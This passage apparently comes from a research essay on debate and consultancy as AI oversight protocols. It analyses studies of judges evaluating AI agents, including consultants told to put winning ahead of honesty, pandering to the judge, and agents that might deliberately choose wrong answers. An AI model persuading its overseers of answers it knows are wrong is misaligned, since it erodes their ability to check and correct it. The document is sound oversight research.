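where a larger $\beta$ means that the agent responds less to its reward. A very large $\beta$ amounts to tossing a coin. If the gap is the same whichever answer is right, the likelihood ratio of the side is $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. In the example it is 1.3 at $\beta=1$ and about 18 at $\beta=0.1$, so the agent is right 57% of the time in one case and 95% in the other. Knowing how the judge responds to each side is therefore not enough to interpret a choice. The judge's response could be identical for two agents, one of whose choices is nearly worthless and the other's strong evidence.

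Their experiment was small, with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. They scored agents by squared error, which gives differences between −2 and 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone, and the agent earns more for agreeing | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument and asks nothing | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
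| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The first row describes pure pandering, where the agent's argument has no effect, so the agent should back whatever the judge already thinks. A pandering agent is still rewarded for backing the truth here because the judge, without any help, gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%. Debate between copies of a model raised that to about 85%. Consultancy did poorly, which is odd because asking questions ought to help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that talking to the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. Only one judge was tested, so the effect may be peculiar to that judge or to how it was told to ask its questions.

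### The main open-role study

Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the agent had a text that the judge could not see: a story from QuALITY, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a GPQA question. In the other six, agent and judge had the same information. These covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics, GPQA without the explanations, and college-level questions with images. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only the last could read images. All of these models are far weaker than current ones.

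With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every task. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was less consistent. On tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On text questions without one, it helped GPT-3.5 ($p=0.037$) and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than without it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case.

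For the open protocols, Kenton and colleagues separated the questions where the model chose the right answer from those where it chose the wrong one. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Judges sided with the protagonist less often in open debate than with the consultant in open consultancy, so they were slightly less accurate when the model's choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

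Overall, judges were more accurate in open consultancy on the questions with a hidden text. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both protocols, and the weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

The comparison on wrong choices is based on few questions. An agent that is right on 88% of 384 questions makes about 46 wrong choices, compared with about 102 for text questions without a hidden text and only 37 for questions with images. If a judge caught half of the wrong choices, sampling error alone would give that figure 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±14, ±10 and ±16 percentage points, respectively. Rerunning the same questions with the answers in a different order doesn't help much, because it adds no new questions.

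### An error in the first version

The first version of the study reported lower accuracy for open consultancy. Roger pointed out in a public comment that, on questions without a hidden text, the weaker judges did only about as well in open consultancy as they did alone, although they could have done better by simply trusting Gemini 1.5 Pro. Roger attributed this to the judges being too suspicious, which was reasonable because they did not know that the consultant was arguing for what it believed.

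This prompted Kenton and colleagues to check their code. They found that they had mistakenly used the direct answer of the weak judge's model, instead of the consultant's, to work out which side the consultant would choose.

In the faulty data for questions without a hidden text, the consultant therefore defended whatever answer the judge would have given alone, which accidentally simulated perfect pandering. A judge who accepts such a consultant's answer is right exactly as often as it would have been alone, and this is the pattern Roger had spotted. The mistake made no difference when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, because the consultant was then the same model.

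The correction raised the weaker judges' accuracy in open consultancy above their accuracy in open debate, to roughly that of Gemini 1.5 Pro's own direct answers. It also made judges in open debate side with the protagonist slightly more often. Their accuracy in open debate could not change, given how the team had built the comparison.

### What relabelled transcripts can measure

In an assigned-role debate, each answer has an advocate, so one of the two debaters always defends the answer the model would have chosen. Kenton and colleagues labelled that debater the protagonist after the debate was over. The label groups debates by whether the protagonist was right, but it doesn't change any verdict. Accuracy in open debate is therefore the same as in assigned-role debate, except for the rare cases in which a judge gave no valid answer.

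In consultancy, relabelling does change the total, because it discards half of the transcripts. The table uses invented figures for 100 questions, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong answer to each.

| Questions | Judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer | Judge's accuracy when it defends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 84 that the model answers correctly | 90% | 65% |
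| 16 that the model answers wrongly | 60% | 15% |

Accuracy in assigned-role consultancy is 71% across all 200 transcripts. With the same verdicts, accuracy in open consultancy is 78%, because only the transcripts in the top-left and bottom-right groups are included.

The judge also appears to get much worse at spotting wrong answers. When the consultant defends a wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is 57% across all 100 questions, but 15% on the 16 that remain after relabelling. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as in assigned-role consultancy when the consultant defended the right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended the wrong one. They suggest that this is because the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. Another reason may be that the model believed these wrong answers, so it had none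 of the reluctance that gave GPT-4 away in the earlier experiment.

Neither the agents nor the judges knew that any side had been chosen. Agents were told that they would be assigned an answer, and consultants were also told that winning came before absolute honesty. Judges were told that the consultant "argues for the correct or incorrect answer". In debates, judges knew which debater defended which answer but not which was the protagonist.

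One of the published transcripts shows how a judge reasons under these instructions. The consultant claims that a program beat a professional Go player in 1996. When asked to name the program and the player, it names only a program and weakens its claim to some time in the 1990s. The judge rejects the answer because the consultant was evasive. This is sensible if a coin flip may have decided the consultant's side. But suppose an undecided judge knew that the consultant had chosen its answer and that such choices were right 84% of the time. The judge should then reject the answer only if consultants on the wrong side were this evasive more than 5.3 times as often as consultants on the right side.

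The experiment shows how judges treat the sides a model would pick, when they don't know it would pick them. It can't show what judges infer from a choice they know about. It also doesn't measure how choosing affects the model, which might argue differently for a side it had committed to, or pick a different side if it had to persuade a judge.

Kenton and colleagues treated the judge's verdict as the answer because they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would get in training, and the judge's acceptance of each side is the right measure for that purpose. Roger would instead have treated the side the consultant argued for as the answer.

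### When an opponent improves the verdict

Whether open debate beats open consultancy depends on how often the agent chooses correctly. Let $G$ be the accuracy that the judge gains from the opponent when the chosen side is wrong, and $L$ the accuracy it loses when the chosen side is right. The agent is right with probability $q$, so the overall change in accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,G-q\,L$$

and debate is better when

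$$\frac{G}{L}>\frac{q}{1-q}\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q<\frac{G}{G+L}$$

The ratio $q/(1-q)$ is again the likelihood ratio of the side. The more reliable the agent's choice, the larger the opponent's gain in accuracy on wrong choices must be relative to the loss on right ones. For example, if the opponent adds 30 points on wrong choices and loses 5 points on right ones, debate improves accuracy only if $q$ is below 0.86.

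| Questions | $q$ | Change in accuracy from adding an opponent, if $G=0.30$ and $L=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 0.88 | −0.8 points |
| No hidden text | 0.84 | +0.6 points |
| With images | 0.71 | +5.2 points |

We can also use the formula to infer from the results how a judge's gain on wrong choices compared with its loss on right ones. On questions without a hidden text, the strongest judge did about equally well in both open protocols, so its gain must have been about 5.3 times its loss. It also did about equally well in both on questions with images, where the ratio was only about 2.4. The weaker judges did better in consultancy on text questions without a hidden text, so their ratio must have been below 5.3. The opponent either helped them too little on wrong choices or confused them too often on right ones.

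Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, which may not suit a safety application. If the first mistake does twice as much harm as the second, the gain counts double, and debate in the same illustration is worth having whenever $q$ is below 0.92.

In training, an agent rewarded for acceptance learns from the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Adding an opponent changes this difference by $G-L$, which is 25 points in the illustration and does not depend on $q$. An opponent can therefore make the verdicts less accurate and still make them a better training signal. Kenton and colleagues make a similar argument for open debate. They warn that training a consultant on a weak judge's verdicts could amplify the consultant's mistakes, because the judge accepts the consultant's wrong choices as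 readily as its right ones.

But their acceptance rates for right and wrong choices come from different questions, whereas an agent deciding what to argue compares two answers to the same question. In the invented table, the judge accepts 90% of the right choices and 85% of the wrong ones, so it looks almost indifferent. On the 84 questions the model answers correctly, though, the judge would accept the right answer 90% of the time and the wrong answer only 35% of the time, which gives the model a strong incentive to stay honest. On the 16 it answers incorrectly, the judge would accept the wrong answer 85% of the time and the right one 60%, so training would reinforce the mistake. An experimenter can tell these cases apart only by keeping the transcripts for the side the agent did not choose. The assigned-role data contain those transcripts, and the agent score difference uses them.

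### Whether judges beat simple agreement

A judge does better than the deference accuracy only if it overrules the agent selectively. Suppose it overrules a share $u_W$ of wrong choices and a share $u_R$ of right ones. Its accuracy is

$$q+(1-q)\,u_W-q\,u_R$$

which exceeds $q$ only when $u_W/u_R$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$. A judge who catches half of an agent's wrong choices can afford to reject about 7% of its right choices when $q$ is 0.88, 10% when $q$ is 0.84 and 20% when $q$ is 0.71.

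If a judge is equally convinced by right and wrong choices, $u_W$ and $u_R$ are the same, and every overruling lowers the judge's expected accuracy as long as $q$ is above one half. Such a judge who overrules 10% of choices at $q=0.84$ is right 77% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues' judges seem to have gained nothing over simply agreeing with the consultant. In open consultancy, the weaker judges ended up at roughly the deference accuracy after the correction, as one would expect of judges who almost always accept the consultant's answer.

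The results for open debate follow from the assigned-role results because the accuracies are the same. On text questions without a hidden text, the deference accuracy is 84%, which is how often Gemini 1.5 Pro is right when it answers alone. It was less accurate as a judge of debates. On questions with a hidden text, the deference accuracy is 88%, which is its score after reading the text, and debate was also less accurate than this. Weaker judges were generally less accurate still. On questions with images, debate accuracy did not differ significantly from the 71% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored alone ($p=0.11$).

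The judges can still be useful. Deference accuracy was high because these models mostly answer plain questions honestly, but a judge who always agreed with a model would give it no incentive to keep doing so and would catch none of its mistakes. If a model began to choose wrong answers deliberately, deference accuracy would fall sharply, while the accuracy of a judge who overruled wrong choices more often than right ones would fall less. Kenton and colleagues did not test this, because they took the sides from Gemini 1.5 Pro's honest answers, and the model had been trained for honesty among other things.

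Later experiments have let agents make a real choice. Elasky and colleagues had proposers defend their own solutions and found gains from adding a critic in three of five pairings. Because the solutions were the proposers' own with or without the critic, these gains don't show the effect of choosing a side. Carro and colleagues compared selected sides with assigned ones, but their questions had no right answers, so the comparison doesn't measure a judge's accuracy.

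### An experiment that would isolate the signal

An experiment to measure how much a judge learns from the choice itself would have to vary who picks the side separately from what the judge knows about who picked it. The agent would first pick a side under the payoff it will actually face. It would also answer the question in a fresh conversation with no payoff attached, to show whether the payoff changed its choice. It would then argue for its chosen side, knowing it had chosen that side. In other sessions on the same questions, it would argue for each side in turn, believing that a coin flip had assigned it.

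| What to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on one transcript, when judges believe that the agent chose the side or that a coin did | What judges infer from the choice |
| Transcripts for the same side of the same question, when the agent chose it or a coin did | What choosing does to the argument |
| Judges who see the question alone, and judges who also see the chosen side but no argument | How much weight judges give to the choice by itself |
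| Verdicts on one debate, with and without the protagonist identified | What it is worth to know who chose |

The first comparison would require some judges to believe something false about the transcript they read. With human judges, the experimenter could avoid lying by giving only the odds. One group would be told, truthfully, that the agent chose its side in 90% of their sessions, and the other group that it chose in 10% of theirs. The experimenter would then compare the two groups' verdicts on the transcripts that both had seen.

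Judges would also need to know how often the agent chooses correctly. Otherwise, a judge who seemed to give the choice too little weight might only have underestimated the agent's accuracy. If the agent chooses correctly 88% of the time, and an argument is equally strong evidence whether its side was chosen or assigned, knowing that the agent chose its side should multiply a judge's odds that the agent is right by 7.3. The correct adjustment may be smaller for a persuasive transcript, since agents probably argue better for wrong answers they choose than for wrong answers a coin assigns. The experimenter can find the correct adjustment by using the labelled answers to check how often the agent was right among transcripts that judges found equally convincing.

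The experiment should include more than one payoff for the agent, since the likelihood ratio can change with the payoff. In the discussion that led to the correction, Roger said the most interesting test would be to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, with a small bonus for wrong answers, and see whether it still learned to defend what it believed. In a simpler version that needs no training, the agent writes eight arguments for each answer and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. Roger pointed out that this is like giving the agent a perfect model of the judge, so it would make chosen sides look less reliable than they would be with an agent that has to guess what will convince the judge.

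Such an experiment would need many more questions than existing experiments have used. To estimate within five percentage points how often judges catch a wrong choice, it would need about 380 wrong choices, which an agent that is right 88% of the time would make in about 3,200 questions. The experimenter could reduce the number of transcripts by having the agent choose sides on all 3,200, running full sessions on every wrong choice but only a sample of the right ones, and then weighting the results by $q$. The experimenter would have to tell judges what share of the choices in their sessions are right, because an agent that is right on 88% of all questions would be right on a much smaller share of the ones they see.

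## How judges respond to a side they know was chosen or assigned

A judge who reasons correctly gives a debater's side no weight as evidence if a coin picked it and considerable weight if a well-informed agent did. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested whether people make this distinction by giving readers similar texts with different accounts of who had picked the side. Their test is close to the first comparison in the experiment just described.

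### When people know the side was assigned

In their first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read an essay of about 200 words for or against Castro's Cuba, which another student had supposedly written in an exam. Some readers saw an exam question that let the writer choose a side, and others saw one that assigned a side. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The readers' own attitudes averaged 32.

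The second experiment presented the text as a draft opening speech for a college debate. The debater had either picked a side or received one from the team's adviser.

| Text, and who picked its side | Estimate if it defended Castro | Estimate if it attacked Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, the student | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer, the instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech, the debater | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
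| Debate speech, the adviser | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

In both experiments, the gap for assigned sides (second and fourth rows) was half as large as the gap for chosen sides. It would have been close to zero if readers had given assigned sides no weight. Readers adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, like the audiences who expected too much of unreviewed films.

Readers of the assigned speech for Castro knew that the debater had little choice, rating the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write a speech for an assigned side, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates of the debater's attitude. In a third experiment, about racial segregation, listeners heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments and still inferred the speaker's attitude from an assigned speech. According to Carleton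 College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers have replicated the effect with this design for more than 30 years, and it seems to occur whichever attitude they study.

Some of this inference may be reasonable, because people may write better when they believe what they write. Suppose half of assigned writers agree with their side, and that 80% of those who agree write a fluent essay, compared with 40% of those who don't. A reader of a fluent essay should then be 67% sure that the writer agrees with the assigned side. Jones and Harris similarly suggest that a speech shows how familiar the speaker is with the arguments.

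Readers also drew a sensible conclusion when a debater did not follow instructions. They rated the debater's attitude at about 40 when the adviser had told the debater to attack Castro and the debater wrote a balanced speech. They rated it at 33 when the adviser had asked for a defence of Castro and the debater wrote the same balanced speech. Only 23 readers took part in this comparison, but the result resembles what happened when GPT-4 defended wrong answers badly and human judges noticed.

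Jones and Harris asked their subjects what the writer believed, not whether the writer was right. An assigned side will mislead a judge about the answer only if the judge infers the speaker's belief from it and then treats that belief as evidence. A judge has more reason to treat the belief as evidence when the speaker is a model that knows more than the judge does.

### When people know the model picked its answer

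In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues studied the opposite case, where judges know that an answer is the model's own. They told their judges that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Study 1 had 192 participants, who each answered four questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

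| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55% |
| After questioning the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| Always adopting the model's answer | 75% |

Together, the two groups scored 71%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always deferring ($p=0.007$). Most of the shortfall came from the group that did not see the two arguments.

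If a model is right 75% of the time, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 3, which justifies multiplying the odds for that answer by 3. Based on mean changes in log odds, participants who had not read the arguments multiplied their odds for the model's answer by about 5, and those who had read them by about 2.9. The conversation gave participants reasons as well as an answer, so these factors measure more than deference. But they suggest that participants who had not read the arguments gave the model's answer at least as much weight as its record justified.

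They still lost accuracy because they rejected more of the model's right answers than its wrong ones. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They therefore rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones, but because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they needed more than three times the rate to do better than always accepting its answer.

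Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught a contradiction in what the model said or worked out the answer by probing the model in several ways. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had nothing to overrule. A model that gave consistent answers would remove much of this advantage.

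Participants who read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong ($p<0.001$), although this comparison was exploratory and the arguments did not significantly raise accuracy overall. Similarly, an opponent helped Kenton and colleagues' AI judges most when the model's choice was wrong. Unlike those judges, the participants did not become noticeably less accurate when the model was right.

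### Research that confirms the model's answer

Study 2 gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools to answer 48 questions each. They read an answer that GPT-4 had chosen and defended, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

The group without the list was right 74% of the time and the group with it 73%, so neither did better than someone who always agreed with GPT-4. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73% overall. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

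Research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident in the answer whenever they found support for any claim in the model's argument. In the example about ice, a judge might confirm that trapped air escapes when ice melts, and become more convinced that the water level rises.

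Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are ones where the material online is misleading, and that material would mislead people too. Comparing the same questions with and without the model's answer would help separate the two explanations, but the group without AI answers was small.

A judge who sees the model's choice before reaching their own conclusion loses an independent check. If a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time reach the same answer, and their errors are independent, that answer is 89% likely to be right. Judges can keep this check by recording their own conclusion before they see the model's side.

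Recchia and colleagues point out that hiding the model's answer may not stop it from influencing the judge. A judge who can guess what the model would have chosen may lean towards that answer before hearing any argument, for example if asked whether a model is telling the truth when it says it is safe. In an assigned-role debate, this judge would have information about the model's choice that the protocol was supposed to exclude.

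### What the two mistakes cost

A judge can make two opposite mistakes, treating an assigned side as chosen or treating a chosen side as assigned. Suppose that the agent chooses correctly 84% of the time, as in Kenton and colleagues' questions with no hidden text. Then

$$\text{odds that the side is right}=\text{odds from all other evidence}\times w$$

where $w$ should be $0.84/0.16=5.25$ if the agent chose the side and 1 if a coin did. The first mistake uses 5.25 where 1 is correct, and the second uses 1 where 5.25 is correct.

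The cost depends on what else the judge knows. Let the other evidence include the judge's own knowledge and the argument, and suppose it is equally good under both protocols and unrelated to the agent's mistakes. Suppose also that this evidence gives the right answer log odds that follow a normal distribution with mean $d^2/2$ and standard deviation $d$, the standard form for evidence that a judge reads correctly. A judge who uses only this evidence is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$. If the side is right with probability $q$, a judge who gives it weight $w$ is right with probability

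$$q\,\Phi\left(\frac d2+\frac{\ln w}{d}\right)+(1-q)\,\Phi\left(\frac d2-\frac{\ln w}{d}\right)$$

with $q=0.5$ for an assigned side and $q=0.84$ for a chosen one.

| Accuracy from the other evidence alone | Assigned side, treated as chosen | Chosen side, treated as chosen | Cost of treating an assigned side as chosen | Cost of treating a chosen side as assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 84% | 10 points | 24 points |
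| 70% | 56% | 85% | 14 points | 15 points |
| 80% | 70% | 88% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 90% | 86% | 94% | 4 points | 4 points |

A judge who treats any side as assigned keeps the accuracy in the first column. When the judge's other evidence is weak, ignoring a real choice lowers accuracy much more than trusting an assigned side does. With no other evidence, ignoring a real choice lowers accuracy by 34 points. Trusting an assigned side doesn't lower it, because the judge was guessing anyway, but it makes the judge 84% confident in an answer that is right only half the time. As the judge's evidence improves, the loss of accuracy from either mistake eventually becomes small.

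Assigned sides had about half the effect of chosen ones on readers in the essay experiments. If a judge halved the log odds in the same way, $w$ would be about 2.3. For a judge who is 70% accurate from other evidence, giving an assigned side this weight would lower accuracy by 5 points, compared with 14 for giving it the full weight of a chosen side. Giving a chosen side half weight would lower accuracy by only about 2 points. Half weight is therefore a reasonable choice for a judge who isn't sure how the side was picked.

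All of this assumes that the agent really chooses correctly 84% of the time under the payoff it faces.

### When nobody tells the judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements about developments such as 3D-printed organs and nuclear fusion. As the consultant, it wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds and was not allowed to concede.

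| Human judges | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after (0 to 100) | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, 80 people | 51%, 49% | 57, 73 | 23% | 20% |
| Debate, 92 people | 41%, 58% | 58, 68 | 4% | 21% |

More than 40% of the people who heard a consultant changed their answer, and almost as many changed to a wrong answer as to a right one. Their confidence rose more than it did in debate, but their accuracy did not improve. Judges would behave this way if they treated the consultant as a knowledgeable adviser, but a persuasive argument could have the same effect on judges who knew the side was assigned.

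The AI judges' instructions named the statement that the consultant was defending but did not mention that it was assigned. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 84% of the time before hearing a consultant and 77% afterwards ($p=0.041$). The model above gives almost exactly this fall for a judge who mistakes an assigned side for one chosen by an agent that is right 84% of the time. But Sonnet's accuracy also fell after debate, from 85% to 79% ($p=0.068$), and in a debate both answers have an advocate, so there is no single side to misread. The arguments probably account for much of the fall after both consultancy and debate.

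In other sessions, the experimenters instructed Sonnet, the judge, to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. The consultant could evidently move this judge in either direction. To measure how much of that movement came from which side the consultant took, the experimenters would have to tell some judges that the side was chosen by a coin flip.

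### Whether language models discount a speaker's motives

Language models can take a speaker's motives into account when someone states them explicitly. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models how good a product was after someone recommended it. The recommendations concerned finance, property and medicine. There were four kinds of speaker, ranging from a stranger to someone close, and each speaker stood to earn one of four known amounts.

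Wu and colleagues compared the answers with a Bayesian model of a listener who considers why the speaker might have made the recommendation. In that model, the speaker cares about

$$\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)R_S$$

where $R_L$ is what the listener gains, $R_S$ is what the speaker gains, and $\lambda$ measures the speaker's goodwill. The researchers asked each language model to rate the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives, and used those ratings to calculate how far each recommendation should have moved it.

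The correlation between predicted and actual influence was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was lower for three models trained to reason at length (0.71 for o1, 0.72 for o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1). DeepSeek-R1's correlation was slightly negative when it was advising a user about a recommendation the user had received.

These abilities hardly carried over to real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave three of the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and every correlation was below 0.2. A sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but to no more than 0.31. The models generally did better on short transcripts, and debate transcripts are long and detailed, so one line in the instructions about who picked the side may have little effect on the verdict.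 All of the models in this study are now old.

Newer models also follow bad advice when they do not know what the adviser wants. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, avoid scams in online listings, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 advised them, with instructions either to help or to mislead.

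| Adviser | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Helpful | 91% |
| Misleading | 31% |

Trusting an unknown adviser can be sensible if most advisers are helpful, so these results alone don't show a failure to reason about motives. But the models' own ratings were evidence that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the value of the action the adviser proposed, the models reliably rated harmful actions lower than useful ones. The researchers then added a program that uses these ratings to keep a running estimate of how useful the adviser has been, and weighs it against the model's own ability. With this program, the models performed about as well under misleading advice as they did without advice, and kept most of the benefit of good advice.

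*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Across six models and more than a million trials, models that could detect fabricated statistics in isolation treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some endorsed a source even after flagging its figures as fabricated in their reasoning. Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges similarly summarised a critic instead of checking it. A model with this gap could note that a consultant's side was assigned and accept the argument anyway.

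Warning a judge to be more sceptical may not fix this. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports that AI agents that readily corrected their wrong answers when a user objected also gave up right ones. Changing the agents' instructions mostly made them more or less willing to concede, without making them better at telling good objections from bad. Claims the agents could not verify, such as a citation or a credential, persuaded them more than forceful wording did.

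A judge's record of rejecting wrong answers is hard to interpret by itself. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an AI verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that another model was told to defend. But in ordinary runs, where the other model had no such instruction, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

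Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning that the agent may have been told to lie lowers these rates to 70% and 40%. With assigned sides, the judge's accuracy is 65% with or without the warning, so the warning looks harmless. With an agent that chooses the correct side 84% of the time, the same warning lowers the judge's accuracy from 82% to 68%.
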